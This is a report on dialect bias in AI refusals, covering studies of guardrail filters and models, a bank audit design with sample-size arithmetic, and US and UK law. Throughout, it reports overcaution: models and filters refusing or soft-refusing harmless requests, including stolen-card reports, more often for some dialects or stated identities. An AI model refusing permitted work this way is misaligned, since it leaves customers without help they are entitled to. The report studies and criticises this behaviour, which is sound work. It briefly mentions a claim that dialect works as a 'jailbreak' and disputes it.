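| Version of the prompt | NSFW-T: harmless prompts blocked | LatentGuard: harmless prompts blocked | OpenAI moderation: harmful prompts caught |
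|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 15.6% | 3.8% | 30.0% |
| AAE | 32.4% | 8.1% | 26.9% |
| Chicano English | 43.8% | 2.8% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean English | 21.3% | 8.6% | 28.5% |
| Indian English | 15.7% | 1.3% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican English | 8.0% | 6.5% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T, an open-source classifier, blocked twice as many harmless prompts in African American English as in standard English, and nearly three times as many in Chicano English. But it blocked fewer in Jamaican English than in standard English. OpenAI's moderation service blocked at most 0.25% of harmless prompts in any variety of English, but it missed more harmful prompts when they were in dialect.

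A filter might make more errors on any unusual text, so the team also added random typos to the standard prompts until they differed from the originals about as much as the dialect versions did. The typos changed NSFW-T's false-positive rate by less than half a percentage point, which is good evidence that it was reacting to the dialect itself. But typos alone raised LatentGuard's false-positive rate by 3.1 points in the test matched to AAE, and AAE raised it by 4.3, so most of that increase may be a general weakness with unusual text.

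The rewritten prompts are the weakest part of the study. In one, a description of a boy in midair on a skateboard was changed to say he was "doing a sick jump trick and stuff", and its toxicity score on NSFW-T rose from 0.05 to 0.92. The team translated the prompts back into standard English and found that the meaning had survived, but no native speakers checked whether anyone would write that way. Some of the effect may come from the way GPT-5.4 imitates AAE.

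In the team's training experiment, a filter trained only on standard English was 95% accurate on average but only 68% accurate for the group it handled worst. Its false-positive rate on dialect prompts differed from its rate on standard English by an average of 11.5 points. When 1% of the training examples (about 40 of roughly 4,150) were in dialect, the difference fell to about 0.1 points. The test prompts came from the same rewriting process as the training prompts, and a filter would do worse on real customers' messages. Even so, a bank that trains its own filter can feasibly collect a few hundred messages from dialect speakers, and may then have less need to adjust its refusal threshold to even out the error rates.

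### Models that misunderstand the question

A message that passes the filter can still fail if the model doesn't understand it. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, tested Rufus, the LLM shopping assistant in Amazon's app. They started with questions Amazon had published as suggestions or examples of what shoppers ask. They used a rule-based program, Multi-VALUE, to convert these into AAE and into Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. They then made each version less formal in stages by removing capitals, removing punctuation and adding typos. This produced 720 prompts, with 120 in each dialect and 120 in standard English.

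A reply counted as unsure if Rufus asked for clarification or claimed not to have the information, and as incorrect if it was false or failed to use the relevant text on the product page. Compared with prompts in standard English, those in Indian and Singaporean English got significantly more unsure replies, and those in AAE, Indian English and Singaporean English got significantly more incorrect ones. Typos widened the gap because Rufus was worse at understanding misspelled questions when they were also in dialect. The test provides weaker evidence on Chicano English because the program left many of those prompts unchanged.

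Many of Rufus's failures came on questions that left out the verb "is". When a question about a specific product included the verb, Rufus answered incorrectly 6% of the time (6 of 108 prompts). When the verb was missing, it failed to answer 69% of the time (25 of 36) and searched for other products instead. For example, when asked "this here jacket machine washable?", it offered links to different jackets. The 36 prompts were variations on a smaller number of questions, so the 69% is imprecise, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

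A bank customer who asks "This card free to use abroad?" might get a list of travel cards instead of an answer, which is a soft refusal. The bank can fix this fairly easily by adding sentences without "is" to its intent classifier's training examples and to the tests it runs before each release.

A model may not produce a usable answer in languages it handles badly. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on safe and unsafe requests in ten African languages, including Swahili, Hausa and isiZulu. Many replies neither answered nor refused, because they were garbled, incomplete or irrelevant. The paper calls this "incidental non-assistance" and warns that a safety test may mistake it for a proper refusal.

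A judge model scored the language quality of the replies out of 100. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, scored 86 in the African languages and 99 in English, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 8 in the African languages and 74 in English. If a bank serves customers in these languages, a weak model's English scores would greatly understate the harm of choosing it.

### Refusals set off by a stated identity

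Haq and Saldías tried to separate the effects of what users say about themselves and how they write. They collected over 24,000 replies from two open models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B. Each model had to complete unfinished sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion or politics, such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of". Some prompts included a short biography that described the user as a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. The others had no biography and gave the instruction in AAE, Singaporean English or, as the control, standard English.

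Qwen never refused, so all the evidence on refusals comes from Gemma, which saw 2,201 prompts in each version.

| Version of the prompt | Soft refusals | Explicit refusals | All refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biography: Black | 630 (28.6%) | 7 | 28.9% |
| Biography: White | 440 (20.0%) | 15 | 20.7% |
| Biography: Singaporean | 408 (18.5%) | 6 | 18.8% |
| AAE, no biography | 116 (5.3%) | 3 | 5.4% |
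| Singaporean English, no biography | 16 (0.7%) | 2 | 0.8% |
| Standard English, no biography | 95 (4.3%) | 5 | 4.5% |

Changing "White" to "Black" in the biography, with the rest of the prompt unchanged, raised the refusal rate by 8.3 percentage points. Adding a biography had a bigger effect: the rate was 16 points higher with the White biography than in the control. The Singaporean biography drew slightly fewer refusals than the White one. Because the study has no biography that leaves race out, its results can't separate the effect of the word "White" from the effect of including any personal detail.

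Almost all of these refusals were soft. Typically the model asked the user to provide the full prompt. Haq and Saldías count this as a refusal, although a clarifying question normally isn't one, because the task was to complete the fragment and the fragments were the same in every version. If Gemma had needed more information, it should have asked equally often in every version. Their argument holds for the gap between groups, but the 28.6% would probably shrink on a task where the user's request was complete.

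The paper also claims that dialect acts as a "jailbreak" that reduces refusals to near zero. The raw counts don't support this for AAE, which had a slightly higher refusal rate than the control (5.4% against 4.5%), a difference of 19 replies that could easily be due to chance.

The claim depends on how the paper's statistical model groups the prompts. The model puts the standard-English control in the same category as the two dialect versions and compares that category with the prompts that had a biography. The main coefficient, a fall of more than 98% in the odds of refusal, compares the control with the White biography, neither of which contains dialect. Refusals fell mostly because the biography was absent. The predicted refusal rates near zero are probably for a typical fragment. Refusals depended heavily on the fragment, so the average rate across all fragments was higher.

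Singaporean English seems to have lowered the refusal rate, to 0.8%. But the study used only one instruction per dialect, and the Singaporean one may have made the task clearer. A different instruction in the same dialect might have had no effect.

The researchers put the biographies in the system prompt. Assistants with a memory feature can store facts about a user there, and a bank might add a customer's details to personalise replies. If the model reacts to those details as Gemma did, the customer could get worse service in every conversation without having mentioned them. The simplest precaution is to leave out any detail the assistant doesn't need to answer the question.

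Haq and Saldías build on earlier work that found a similar pattern with other traits. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B gave less accurate answers and withheld information more often when a biography described the user as less educated, less fluent in English or from outside the US. Bank customers often volunteer such details, for instance when asking for a simpler explanation.

A larger study suggests that identity matters less than the choice of model. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 open models how a particular person, such as "a Muslim person", would label a text. They used 15 identities, nine wordings and three tasks. Two tasks were sensitive (rating how offensive or how polite a text was) and one tested logic (whether one sentence followed from another).

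On average, the models refused 14.7% of the offensiveness prompts, 5.6% of the politeness prompts and 1.4% of the logic prompts. Refusal rates varied much more between models than between prompt types. Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the offensiveness prompts, while the newer Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1%. Newer models mostly refused less, but Google's Gemma 2 9B refused 13%, compared with 0.2% for the earlier Gemma 7B.

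Refusal rates still varied with identity. Across the two sensitive tasks, the models refused 14.7% of prompts about a Black person, 12.3% about a White person, 8.3% about a Muslim person and 4.2% about an able-bodied person. The high rate for "White" suggests that the models were reacting to racial words in general, not only to minority groups. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues rank the model as the strongest influence on refusals, followed by the task, the identity and the wording. They conclude that earlier research overestimated the effect of identity.

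This is mildly reassuring for a bank, because most banking questions are closer to the logic task, where refusals were rare. A Muslim customer's question about interest is less likely to prompt a refusal than a request to guess what a Muslim person would find offensive. But some models refused more often than the task average, so a bank still has to check the one it uses.

A model can also treat a writer worse without refusing. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence, politeness and aggression. Each pair expressed the same intent in AAE and in standard English. The models rated the AAE tweets lower on most good traits. The gap widened when the models rated both tweets together, and widened further when the dialect was named. A bank's model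 would make similar comparisons if the bank used it to rank complaints by urgency or to choose which chats an employee should see first.

The true effect may be smaller than the one measured with these tweets. Harvey and colleagues found that the workers who wrote the standard-English versions in the same dataset had often also made them more formal. In over 10% of pairs, the AAE tweet contained more swear words than its standard-English version. A model that rated those AAE tweets as ruder could have been responding to the swearing.

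### Safety training mostly in English

Developers teach models what to refuse using examples mostly in standard English. Other languages and dialects are scarce even in the general text that models learn from first. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Njuguna and Feng, 2026) reports that about 43% of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages used for training, is in English and 0.01% is in Swahili. Haq and Saldías cite research that puts African American English (AAE) at between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training sets.

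Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 4,900 unfinished sentences about social groups, each in English and in Swahili. One template began "A [group] is known for". GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts (3.4%) and none of the Swahili ones. Gemini refused none in either language. GPT-5.2 had evidently learned to treat certain English phrases with caution, but not their Swahili equivalents.

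Of the 169 refusals, 104 concerned race or ethnicity. The paper gives refusal rates of 17.8% for "Black person", 11.8% for "Asian person" and 8.9% for "Jewish person", but these look like shares of the 169 refusals, since they match counts of 30, 20 and 15. If so, and if each group appeared in all 50 templates, GPT-5.2 refused about 60% of the English prompts about a Black person (30 of 50).

It is debatable whether these refusals were false. Zhang and colleagues count them as false because the templates were neutral, but a sentence that begins "A Black person is known for" invites a stereotype, and a judge model labelled more than 40% of GPT-5.2's completions in each language as stereotyped. For race alone, the share was 39% in English and 51% in Swahili, partly because GPT-5.2 refused more often in English and a refusal contains no stereotype. The Swahili prompts came from Google Translate,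 and native speakers found systematic errors in them.

Guardrails show the same unevenness. Azime and colleagues tested how well guardrails separate safe from unsafe requests in African languages, and nearly half of the specialised ones had an F1 score of 53 or less out of 100. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harmful requests, while the other guardrails tended to flag safe ones. A bank in Lagos or Nairobi could therefore get too many false refusals or too little protection, depending on which product it bought. General-purpose commercial models made far fewer errors of both kinds.

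A filter can also misjudge prompts in a language it officially supports, because usage differs from place to place. Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, tested guardrails on 665 real and adapted prompts in the Mandarin used in Taiwan. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 2.6% of the safe prompts, the strict setting of Qwen3Guard flagged 3.9%, and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 7.0%. Of Qwen3Guard's 21 false positives, 18 were about politics. One was a request for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president, which is ordinary in Taiwan but sensitive in some other Mandarin-speaking places.

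Chu and colleagues then trained Llama Guard 3 further on about 16,000 Taiwanese examples. Its false-positive rate fell to 0.2%, and the share of unsafe prompts it caught rose from 56% to 94%. The test prompts came from the same collection as the training examples, which helps its scores, but the result shows that training on local examples can reduce both kinds of error. A bank could apply the same method to the words its customers use for money, debt and family.

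### Testing a bank's assistant

None of these tests used a bank's assistant, and most of the English dialect prompts came from software or researchers' templates. The results also differed between systems. NSFW-T blocked AAE more often than standard English, Rufus gave worse answers to it, OpenAI's moderation service screened it less, and Gemma 3 refused it about as often. A bank can't tell from this evidence which way its assistant will err, or whether it will err at all. It has to test the assistant and count wrong answers and missed violations as well as refusals.

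The natural design is a paired-prompt audit, in which each request goes to the assistant in two or more versions that differ in only one respect. Harvey and colleagues had to type their questions into Amazon's app by hand. They also built an imitation of Rufus from another model, and its unsure replies matched the real ones more than 90% of the time. A bank can do better than either method because it can run the whole system automatically, with its filters and documents in place. The audit has five steps:

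1. Collect several hundred real customer requests and remove personal data. Choose ones that the assistant can answer lawfully from the bank's documents, and include plenty of fraud reports, disputes and money worries. Add a separate set of requests that the assistant should refuse, to find out whether it screens some customers less.
2. Have speakers of each dialect or language write the requests as they would to their own bank. Have other people write the standard-English versions just as informally, so that the pairs don't differ in politeness, swearing or punctuation.
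3. Send every version through the full system from identical test accounts, with a new conversation each time. Record which component blocked the message and which passages the search found.
4. Have reviewers judge whether each reply gave the customer what they asked for, without telling them which version produced it. They should record wrong answers, explicit refusals, soft refusals, abstentions, clarifying questions and handoffs separately.
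5. Compare the versions, and use the records from step 3 to find the cause of any gap.

The choice of versions determines what the audit can show. These are invented examples.

| Version | Example | What a different result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English | "Is this card free to use abroad?" | This is the baseline |
| Dialect feature | "This card free to use abroad?" | The system mishandles the dialect |
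| Typos | "Is this crad free to use abraod?" | The system mishandles unusual text in general |
| Personal detail | "I'm a sales executive. Is this card free to use abroad?" | Any personal remark changes the reply |
| Personal detail and identity | "I'm a Black sales executive. Is this card free to use abroad?" | The identity changes the reply, if the result also differs from that for the personal detail alone |
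| Another language | "¿Puedo usar esta tarjeta gratis en el extranjero?" | The system works less well in Spanish |

In voice banking, software turns the customer's speech into text before any filter or model receives it. Haq and Saldías cite research that found speech recognition works better for some varieties of English than for others. If the software transcribes "freeze my card" as "fees on my card", a thief can keep using the card even if every later component works correctly. The bank should therefore have speakers of different dialects record the test requests, and compare the transcripts as well as the replies.

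### How many messages the audit needs

Small audits miss real gaps. Suppose that the assistant falsely refuses 5% of requests in standard English and 8% in a dialect. The bank wants no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap (5% significance), and an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real (80% power). If the two groups of messages are independent samples, the number needed in each group is

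(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) ÷ (0.08 − 0.05)² = 7.84 × 0.1211 ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 1,055.

The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. The bracket in the middle measures how much the two refusal rates would vary by chance. The divisor is the square of the gap, so small gaps take many more messages to detect. Separating 5% from 10% takes about 430 messages per group, while separating 5% from 6% takes about 8,150. Detecting the gap that Haq and Saldías recorded between AAE and the control, 5.4% against 4.5%, would take about 9,100 per group, roughly four times as many as they had.

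Pairing the messages usually reduces the number needed. Some requests are hard in any dialect, and when the assistant refuses both versions, the pair provides no information about unequal treatment. McNemar's test, which Kim and colleagues used, uses only the pairs with different outcomes. If 4.5% of requests fail only in dialect and 1.5% fail only in standard English, about 520 pairs are enough. That is 1,040 messages in total, compared with 2,110 for two independent groups. This table shows a typical result, with invented counts.

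| | Standard version answered | Standard version refused |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect version answered | 471 | 8 |
| Dialect version refused | 23 | 18 |

The assistant refused 41 of the 520 dialect versions (7.9%) and 26 of the standard ones (5.0%). In 31 pairs it refused only one version, and in 23 of those it refused the dialect version. If dialect made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 1% of the time. The bank would have good reason to look for the cause, whether or not the gap breached discrimination law.

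The calculation assumes the requests are all different. A thousand rewrites of 30 questions contain much less information than a thousand separate questions, because one badly handled question can produce dozens of refusals. Testing several dialects also raises the risk of a false alarm. With five independent comparisons at 5% significance, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23%. Harvey and colleagues used a standard correction for this.

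An overall result can also hide a gap among the customers with the most to lose. If fraud reports make up 5% of a sample of 1,055 messages per group, the audit contains about 53 fraud reports per group, far too few to distinguish a 5% refusal rate from an 8% one. A bank that wants to know whether it turns away fraud victims more often when they write in dialect needs a separate sample of fraud reports, as large as the sample for everything else.

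## When a refusal breaches consumer-protection law

The main consumer-protection laws on banking give banks duties that begin when a customer does something specific, such as reporting a stolen card, disputing a charge or asking for a loan. These laws do not mention false refusals, but a refusal can breach one of these duties if it stops the bank from acting on the customer's message. For example, if an assistant refuses to take a report of a stolen card, the bank may have to pay for whatever the thief buys.

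### A stolen card reported in chat

In the US, Regulation E covers debit cards, cash machines and most electronic transfers from personal accounts. It caps what a customer can lose to unauthorised transfers, and the cap depends on how soon the customer tells the bank. There are three tiers, which guides such as Wipfli's *Regulation E consumer liability* explain for banks:

- The customer owes at most $50 after reporting a lost or stolen card within two business days of discovering the loss.
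- The customer owes at most $500 after reporting it later than that.
- There is no cap on transfers made more than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing the first unauthorised one, if the customer had still not reported it and a report would have prevented them.

Under eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, the customer owes nothing, not even the $50, unless the bank has made certain disclosures about liability and how to report a problem. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, a bank can't raise the caps by contract or because the customer was careless, for instance by writing the PIN on the card.

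Suppose a customer discovers on Monday morning that a thief has her debit card and has already spent $40. She writes in the bank app's chat, "Someone stole my card and is buying things with it. Stop them." An input guardrail mistakes this for a request for help committing fraud and returns "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." She concludes that she has to go to a branch, and gets there on Saturday. The thief spends another $400 by Wednesday night, when the two business days run out, and another $900 on Thursday and Friday.

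| When she gave notice | She owes | The bank bears |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, in the chat | $40 | $1,300 |
| Saturday, at the branch | $500 | $840 |

If the chat counts as a report, she owes only what the thief took before she sent the message, because that is less than $50. If it doesn't, she owes $50 for the first two business days plus the $900 taken afterward, capped at $500 in total. To collect more than $50, the bank must also show that a report within two business days would have prevented the later spending, which would be awkward to argue when its own records contain such a report.

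If she never goes to the branch and the thief takes another $3,000 after the 60 days, she could owe $3,500 without the Monday notice but still only $40 with it.

The customer has the stronger argument that she gave notice on Monday. Under Regulation E, a customer gives notice by taking the steps reasonably necessary to provide the relevant information, whether or not any particular employee receives it. She can do this in person, by phone or in writing, and written notice counts as given when she sends it by a usual means. The official commentary accepts a report made in a reasonable manner even if the customer used a different address or phone number from the one the bank specified. She doesn't have to give the card number if the bank can identify the account, which it could do here because she was logged in. On this reading, her message counts as notice even if a filter blocked it.

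The bank's best argument is that a chat window was not a reasonable place to report a theft. This is plausible if the app showed a "lock card" button beside the chat, or if the assistant replied, "I can't do that here. Call this number now to stop the card." The argument is much weaker if the assistant said only, "I can't help with that."

The regulation also treats notice as given when the bank becomes aware of circumstances suggesting an unauthorised transfer. A court would have to decide whether a bank is aware of a message that its software labelled as fraud and rejected, and no published decision appears to have done so. The bank must prove that the customer is liable, so gaps in its chat records may hurt its case more than hers, especially if she took a screenshot.

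### The duty to investigate

The same message starts a separate process under Regulation E, which requires a bank to investigate errors. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Procedures and Consumer Liability Limits for Unauthorized Electronic Fund Transfers* lists unauthorised transfers, incorrect transfers and the bank's own arithmetic mistakes among these errors. A phone call or written message is enough if it reaches the bank within 60 days of the statement that first shows the error.

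A customer must assert that something is wrong to start the error-resolution process. Asking whether a payment has gone through does not start it, according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.11 Procedures for Resolving Errors*. So an assistant that refuses to answer "Did my rent go out?" is unhelpful but does not breach this duty. Ignoring "My rent went out twice" can be a breach, because that is a notice of error.

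The bank normally has 10 business days from that notice to reach a decision. It can take up to 45 days if it credits the disputed money to the account in the meantime, and up to 90 for some transactions, including debit card purchases in shops and transfers from abroad. It must correct an error within one business day of finding it. If the bank's filter has discarded the notice, the bank doesn't know that these deadlines are running.

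Banks have more control over where customers send these notices than over where they report a stolen card. The commentary lets a bank require customers to use a particular phone number or address, as long as it has reasonable procedures for referring those who try another route. A refusal that gives the disputes team's number could therefore be lawful where a bare refusal is not, which is a strong reason to include the number in every refusal that might concern a disputed payment, including those from a filter.

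Human staff make the same mistake. Wipfli's *Regulation E*, a guide to common violations, reports that employees, especially front-line staff, sometimes fail to send error notices promptly to the department that investigates them. A badly set filter can lose more notices than one badly trained employee because it can miss every notice with similar wording.

A customer who sues under the statute behind Regulation E can recover actual losses, legal costs and between $100 and $1,000 in additional damages. In a class action, the additional damages can reach $500,000 or 1% of the bank's net worth, whichever is lower.

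### Disputed charges on a credit card

Regulation Z covers credit cards. If a thief uses a credit card, the customer owes at most $50, no matter how late they report it. The rule on giving notice is similar to the one for debit cards, so the Monday message in the example would probably count as notice here too.

Other disputes, such as a charge for goods that never arrived, have stricter formal requirements. Under the CFPB's published version of Regulation Z, a billing error notice must be in writing and reach the card issuer's address for disputes within 60 days of the first statement showing the error. It must also identify the customer and, as far as possible, give the type, date and amount of the error and the customer's reasons for believing there is one (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018). The issuer then has 30 days to acknowledge the notice in writing, unless it has already resolved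 the dispute. It must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles and no later than 90 days, and until then it may not try to collect the disputed amount or report it as overdue.

A chat message meets the writing requirement if the issuer has told customers they can send billing disputes there. If it has given them only a postal address or a web form, a refusal in the chat probably doesn't breach the billing rules.

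The customer can still lose those rights. Someone who types "I never got the sofa" and receives a soft refusal, such as "Thanks for letting us know! Here's how disputes work", may think the dispute is open and let the 60 days pass. An explicit refusal that gave the correct address for disputes would have done less harm.

### Unfair, deceptive or abusive practices

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 applies to some refusals that these detailed rules do not cover. It bans unfair, deceptive or abusive practices in consumer finance, without listing the customer requests to which the ban applies.

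A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. One refused question would almost never meet this test, but thousands of refused fraud reports might, because small losses to many people can add up to substantial injury. The bank would answer that customers could have phoned and that the filter also stops criminals. Both arguments are weaker if the phone line sends callers back to the app, or if managers had seen the refusal figures and could have reduced them cheaply.

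A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their decisions. This definition clearly covers an assistant that writes "I've logged your dispute" when it has logged nothing. It might also cover an advertisement for "24-hour help with disputes" if the assistant turns most disputes away. Telling a customer "I can't take disputes here, but you can submit one using this form" is not misleading.

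Abusive practices include taking unreasonable advantage of a customer's inability to protect their own interests. Setting an assistant to refuse all fee refund requests might qualify. An oversensitive filter is harder to fit into the definition if the bank gains little from it.

Customers can't sue under the federal ban, but many states have similar laws that let them sue. Federal regulators enforce the ban, and state attorneys general have some power to enforce it too.

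Section 1034(c) of Dodd-Frank is also relevant, and though less familiar, it fits false refusals better. It requires banks with more than $10 billion in assets to comply in a timely manner when customers request information that the bank holds about their accounts or products. Exceptions include confidential commercial information and material collected to prevent fraud. A question such as "What fees have you charged me this year?" falls well within the duty. If an assistant refuses to answer it and the bank offers no other quick way to find out, the bank could be in breach even if the customer loses no money.

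### Refusing customers who ask about credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds that include race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. The CFPB implements the Act through Regulation B, whose general rule covers all dealings between an applicant and a lender, including how the lender runs accounts and treats late payers (*§ 1002.4 General rules*). The rule generally protects people who have asked for credit or already have it, so it covers a cardholder asking for a payment plan but not a saver asking about interest on a deposit.

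One of the regulation's examples of illegal treatment is a lender that gives men more comprehensive information than it gives women in a similar position. A lender can do the same through its assistant's soft refusals, for example if the assistant explains five mortgages to a man but sends a woman with the same finances to a general help page because of her sex. Under the commentary, such treatment is illegal whether or not anyone consciously intended it.

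A separate rule stops lenders from discouraging people before they apply. The CFPB narrowed it in a final rule of April 2026, which took effect on 21 July. Until then, a lender could not make a statement that would discourage a reasonable person, on a prohibited ground, from applying, and the commentary extended this to "acts or practices". The rule now covers only spoken or written words and images directed at applicants or possible applicants, and only if the lender knows, or has reason to know, that they would make a reasonable person expect a denial or worse terms because of a protected characteristic.

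Suppose a customer writes, "I'm retired. Can I apply for a credit card?" If the assistant answers "It's not worth applying", it comes very close to one of the CFPB's examples of a prohibited statement, in which a lender tells a retired applicant not to bother. "I can't help with that" is much less clearly prohibited. It is a written statement, but a reasonable person might well blame the software and not their age. An error message or an endless typing animation would be an even weaker basis for a claim of discouragement, because it doesn't suggest anything about the customer's chances.

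The words "should know" could matter for a bank that has tested its assistant. If its audit shows that customers who mention retirement get discouraging replies, the bank can no longer plausibly claim it didn't know. A bank that never tested its assistant might have a better excuse, although a regulator could argue that any competent lender would have done so.

### Whether dialect can stand in for race or national origin

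Dialect is not one of ECOA's prohibited grounds. For decades, the most promising claim for a customer whom an assistant refused because of dialect would have been disparate impact, meaning that a neutral policy falls more heavily on a protected group and the lender can't justify it. The customer would not have had to prove that the bank meant to discriminate.

The April 2026 rule removed the disparate-impact theory, also known as the effects test, from Regulation B. A neutral criterion now breaches the regulation only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. How the rule applies to an AI assistant's refusal depends on why the assistant refused.

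| Cause of the unequal refusals | Likely position under Regulation B since July 2026 |
|---|---|
| The model refuses more often when applicants state that they are Black | Different treatment because of race, which is illegal without a conscious intent to discriminate |
| Staff set a filter to divert messages in AAE so that fewer Black customers apply | A deliberate proxy for race, which is illegal |
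| A filter picks up dialect features by accident and blocks more messages from Black customers | Probably no breach, because nobody chose dialect in order to disadvantage them |

The accidental filter resembles the faults that Kim and colleagues measured and is probably the most common of the three situations. Under the rule, the law is therefore strongest when the model reacts to a stated identity and weakest when it reacts to how someone writes.

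In an employment case, *Fragante v. City and County of Honolulu* (1989), a federal appeals court recognised that accent and national origin are often closely connected, though it ruled for the employer because the job required clear speech. Other courts have been less willing to treat a cultural trait as race. In a 2016 case about an employer's ban on dreadlocks, another appeals court held that the law protects characteristics a person can't change. A bank would argue that a customer who also speaks standard English can choose to write in it. The customer would reply that many people can't do so comfortably, and that a person reporting a theft shouldn't have to translate first. No published credit case appears to have decided whether African American English (AAE) can stand in for race.

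It is also uncertain what happens if a bank keeps a filter after an audit reveals a gap. In constitutional cases, the Supreme Court has distinguished between acting because of an effect on a group and acting in spite of it. A bank that keeps the filter to save money is acting in spite of the effect. But if a cheap replacement was available and the bank can't explain why it rejected it, the audit becomes evidence that the bank's stated reason was a pretext.

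### The dispute over the new rule

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) rests mainly on the wording of ECOA, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" the listed grounds. Other civil rights laws refer to results. The Fair Housing Act, for example, bans acts that "otherwise make unavailable" a home, and the Supreme Court relied on those words when it allowed disparate-impact claims in housing. The CFPB also argued that the effects test pushed lenders to consider race when designing policies, and could burden developers and users of AI that might widen access to credit.

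Opponents answered that Congress passed ECOA soon after the Supreme Court had recognised disparate impact in employment law, and that, according to a 1976 Senate report, courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices. They also thought disparate impact was especially important for AI models, where intent is hard to prove. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted its proposal unchanged. Some appeals courts had accepted disparate-impact claims under ECOA, but the CFPB dismissed those decisions as brief, with little analysis of the act's text. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether ECOA allows such claims.

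The consumer group NCLC argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that the rule also weakens the ban on discouragement. The plaintiffs in *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (National Fair Housing Alliance, 2026) asked a federal court in Washington on 27 May to strike the changes down. They did not seek a preliminary injunction, so the new rule applies while the case continues. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that written arguments will run until 12 January 2027 and expects the losing side to appeal.

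A bank still can't ignore unequal effects. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and allows disparate-impact claims, and some state laws do the same for other credit. If the court strikes down the CFPB rule, ECOA's five-year time limit would allow claims over refusals happening now. But ECOA protects lenders who followed an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later finds it invalid, so a bank would have a defence for refusals made while the rule was in force.

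### What remains of the CFPB's work on chatbots

Besides its warning about missed disputes, the CFPB's 2023 review of chatbots noted that systems trained on few dialects can make it hard for some customers to get help. But according to a note in the review, it imposes no obligations and does not interpret any law, so a customer can't sue over it and a bank gains no protection by following it. It is best read as a list of ways a chatbot might break existing rules.

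The CFPB went further in October 2023, when it issued an advisory opinion on section 1034(c), the duty to answer customers' requests for information. It said a bank could breach this duty by making customers deal with a chatbot that doesn't understand their requests or respond to them adequately. This was the closest any federal guidance came to addressing false refusals. The CFPB withdrew the opinion in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Section 1034(c) remains in force, but no official interpretation now applies it to chatbots.

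In August 2024 the CFPB also announced plans for a rule that would let callers reach a person by pressing a single button, and said it would identify when the use of chatbots was unlawful. It had not proposed a rule when its leadership changed in early 2025. The new leadership then told staff to halve the number of examinations and leave more enforcement to the states.

The CFPB promised at the end of its review to monitor chatbots closely, but a large US bank now has less reason to expect a federal examiner to ask about its refusal rate. Regulations E and Z still apply, and customers can enforce both in court.

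### The UK's Consumer Duty

British rules come closer to a general duty not to refuse without good reason. The Consumer Duty, which took effect for most products in July 2023, requires firms to provide support that meets customers' needs, including those of vulnerable customers. It also requires firms to ensure that customers do not face unreasonable barriers when they make an enquiry, switch products, complain or cancel.

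The duty allows reasonable friction. A bank can ask for proof of identity or slow down a suspicious transfer, and it does not have to answer every question in the chat, but its support as a whole must work. A bank would probably meet the duty if a false refusal were followed by a prompt handoff to a human agent. The duty would be harder to meet for a digital-only bank whose assistant is the main way to get support and whose help pages send customers back to the assistant.

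In its guidance, the FCA expects firms to make leaving or complaining at least as easy as buying. A bank could test its assistant against this by asking "How do I apply for a loan?" and "How do I complain about my loan?" a few hundred times each, in different words. If the assistant refused 1% of the first question and 12% of the second, the bank would struggle to argue that the difference was reasonable. The duty also requires firms to monitor outcomes for different groups of customers, which is hard to do without counting refusals.

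When an assistant blocks a complaint, the bank faces a more immediate risk. Under the FCA's rules, a complaint is any expression of dissatisfaction, spoken or written, justified or not, that alleges financial loss, distress or inconvenience. The customer doesn't need to fill in a form or use the word "complaint", so "You lot charged me twice and now I can't pay my rent" counts. The bank usually has eight weeks to send a final response, and less for many payment complaints. After that, the customer can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, even if the bank never found the message.

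The UK's Payment Services Regulations deal more directly with the stolen-card question raised in the American example. A customer normally owes no more than £35 for transactions made before reporting the theft and nothing for those made afterwards, unless the customer acted fraudulently. Banks must provide a suitable way to report a theft at any time, and if a bank doesn't, an honest customer is not liable for the losses. A working phone line would usually meet this requirement, so a broken chat matters most when the bank directs customers to report thefts there.

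UK law also still allows the kind of claim that the CFPB removed from Regulation B. Under the Equality Act 2010, a service provider can be liable for indirect discrimination if a neutral practice puts people of one ethnic or national origin at a particular disadvantage and is not a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. A filter that blocked Jamaican English more often than other dialects could fall under this rule without proof of intent. The bank would have to show that it needed that filter, which would be harder if a more accurate one were available.

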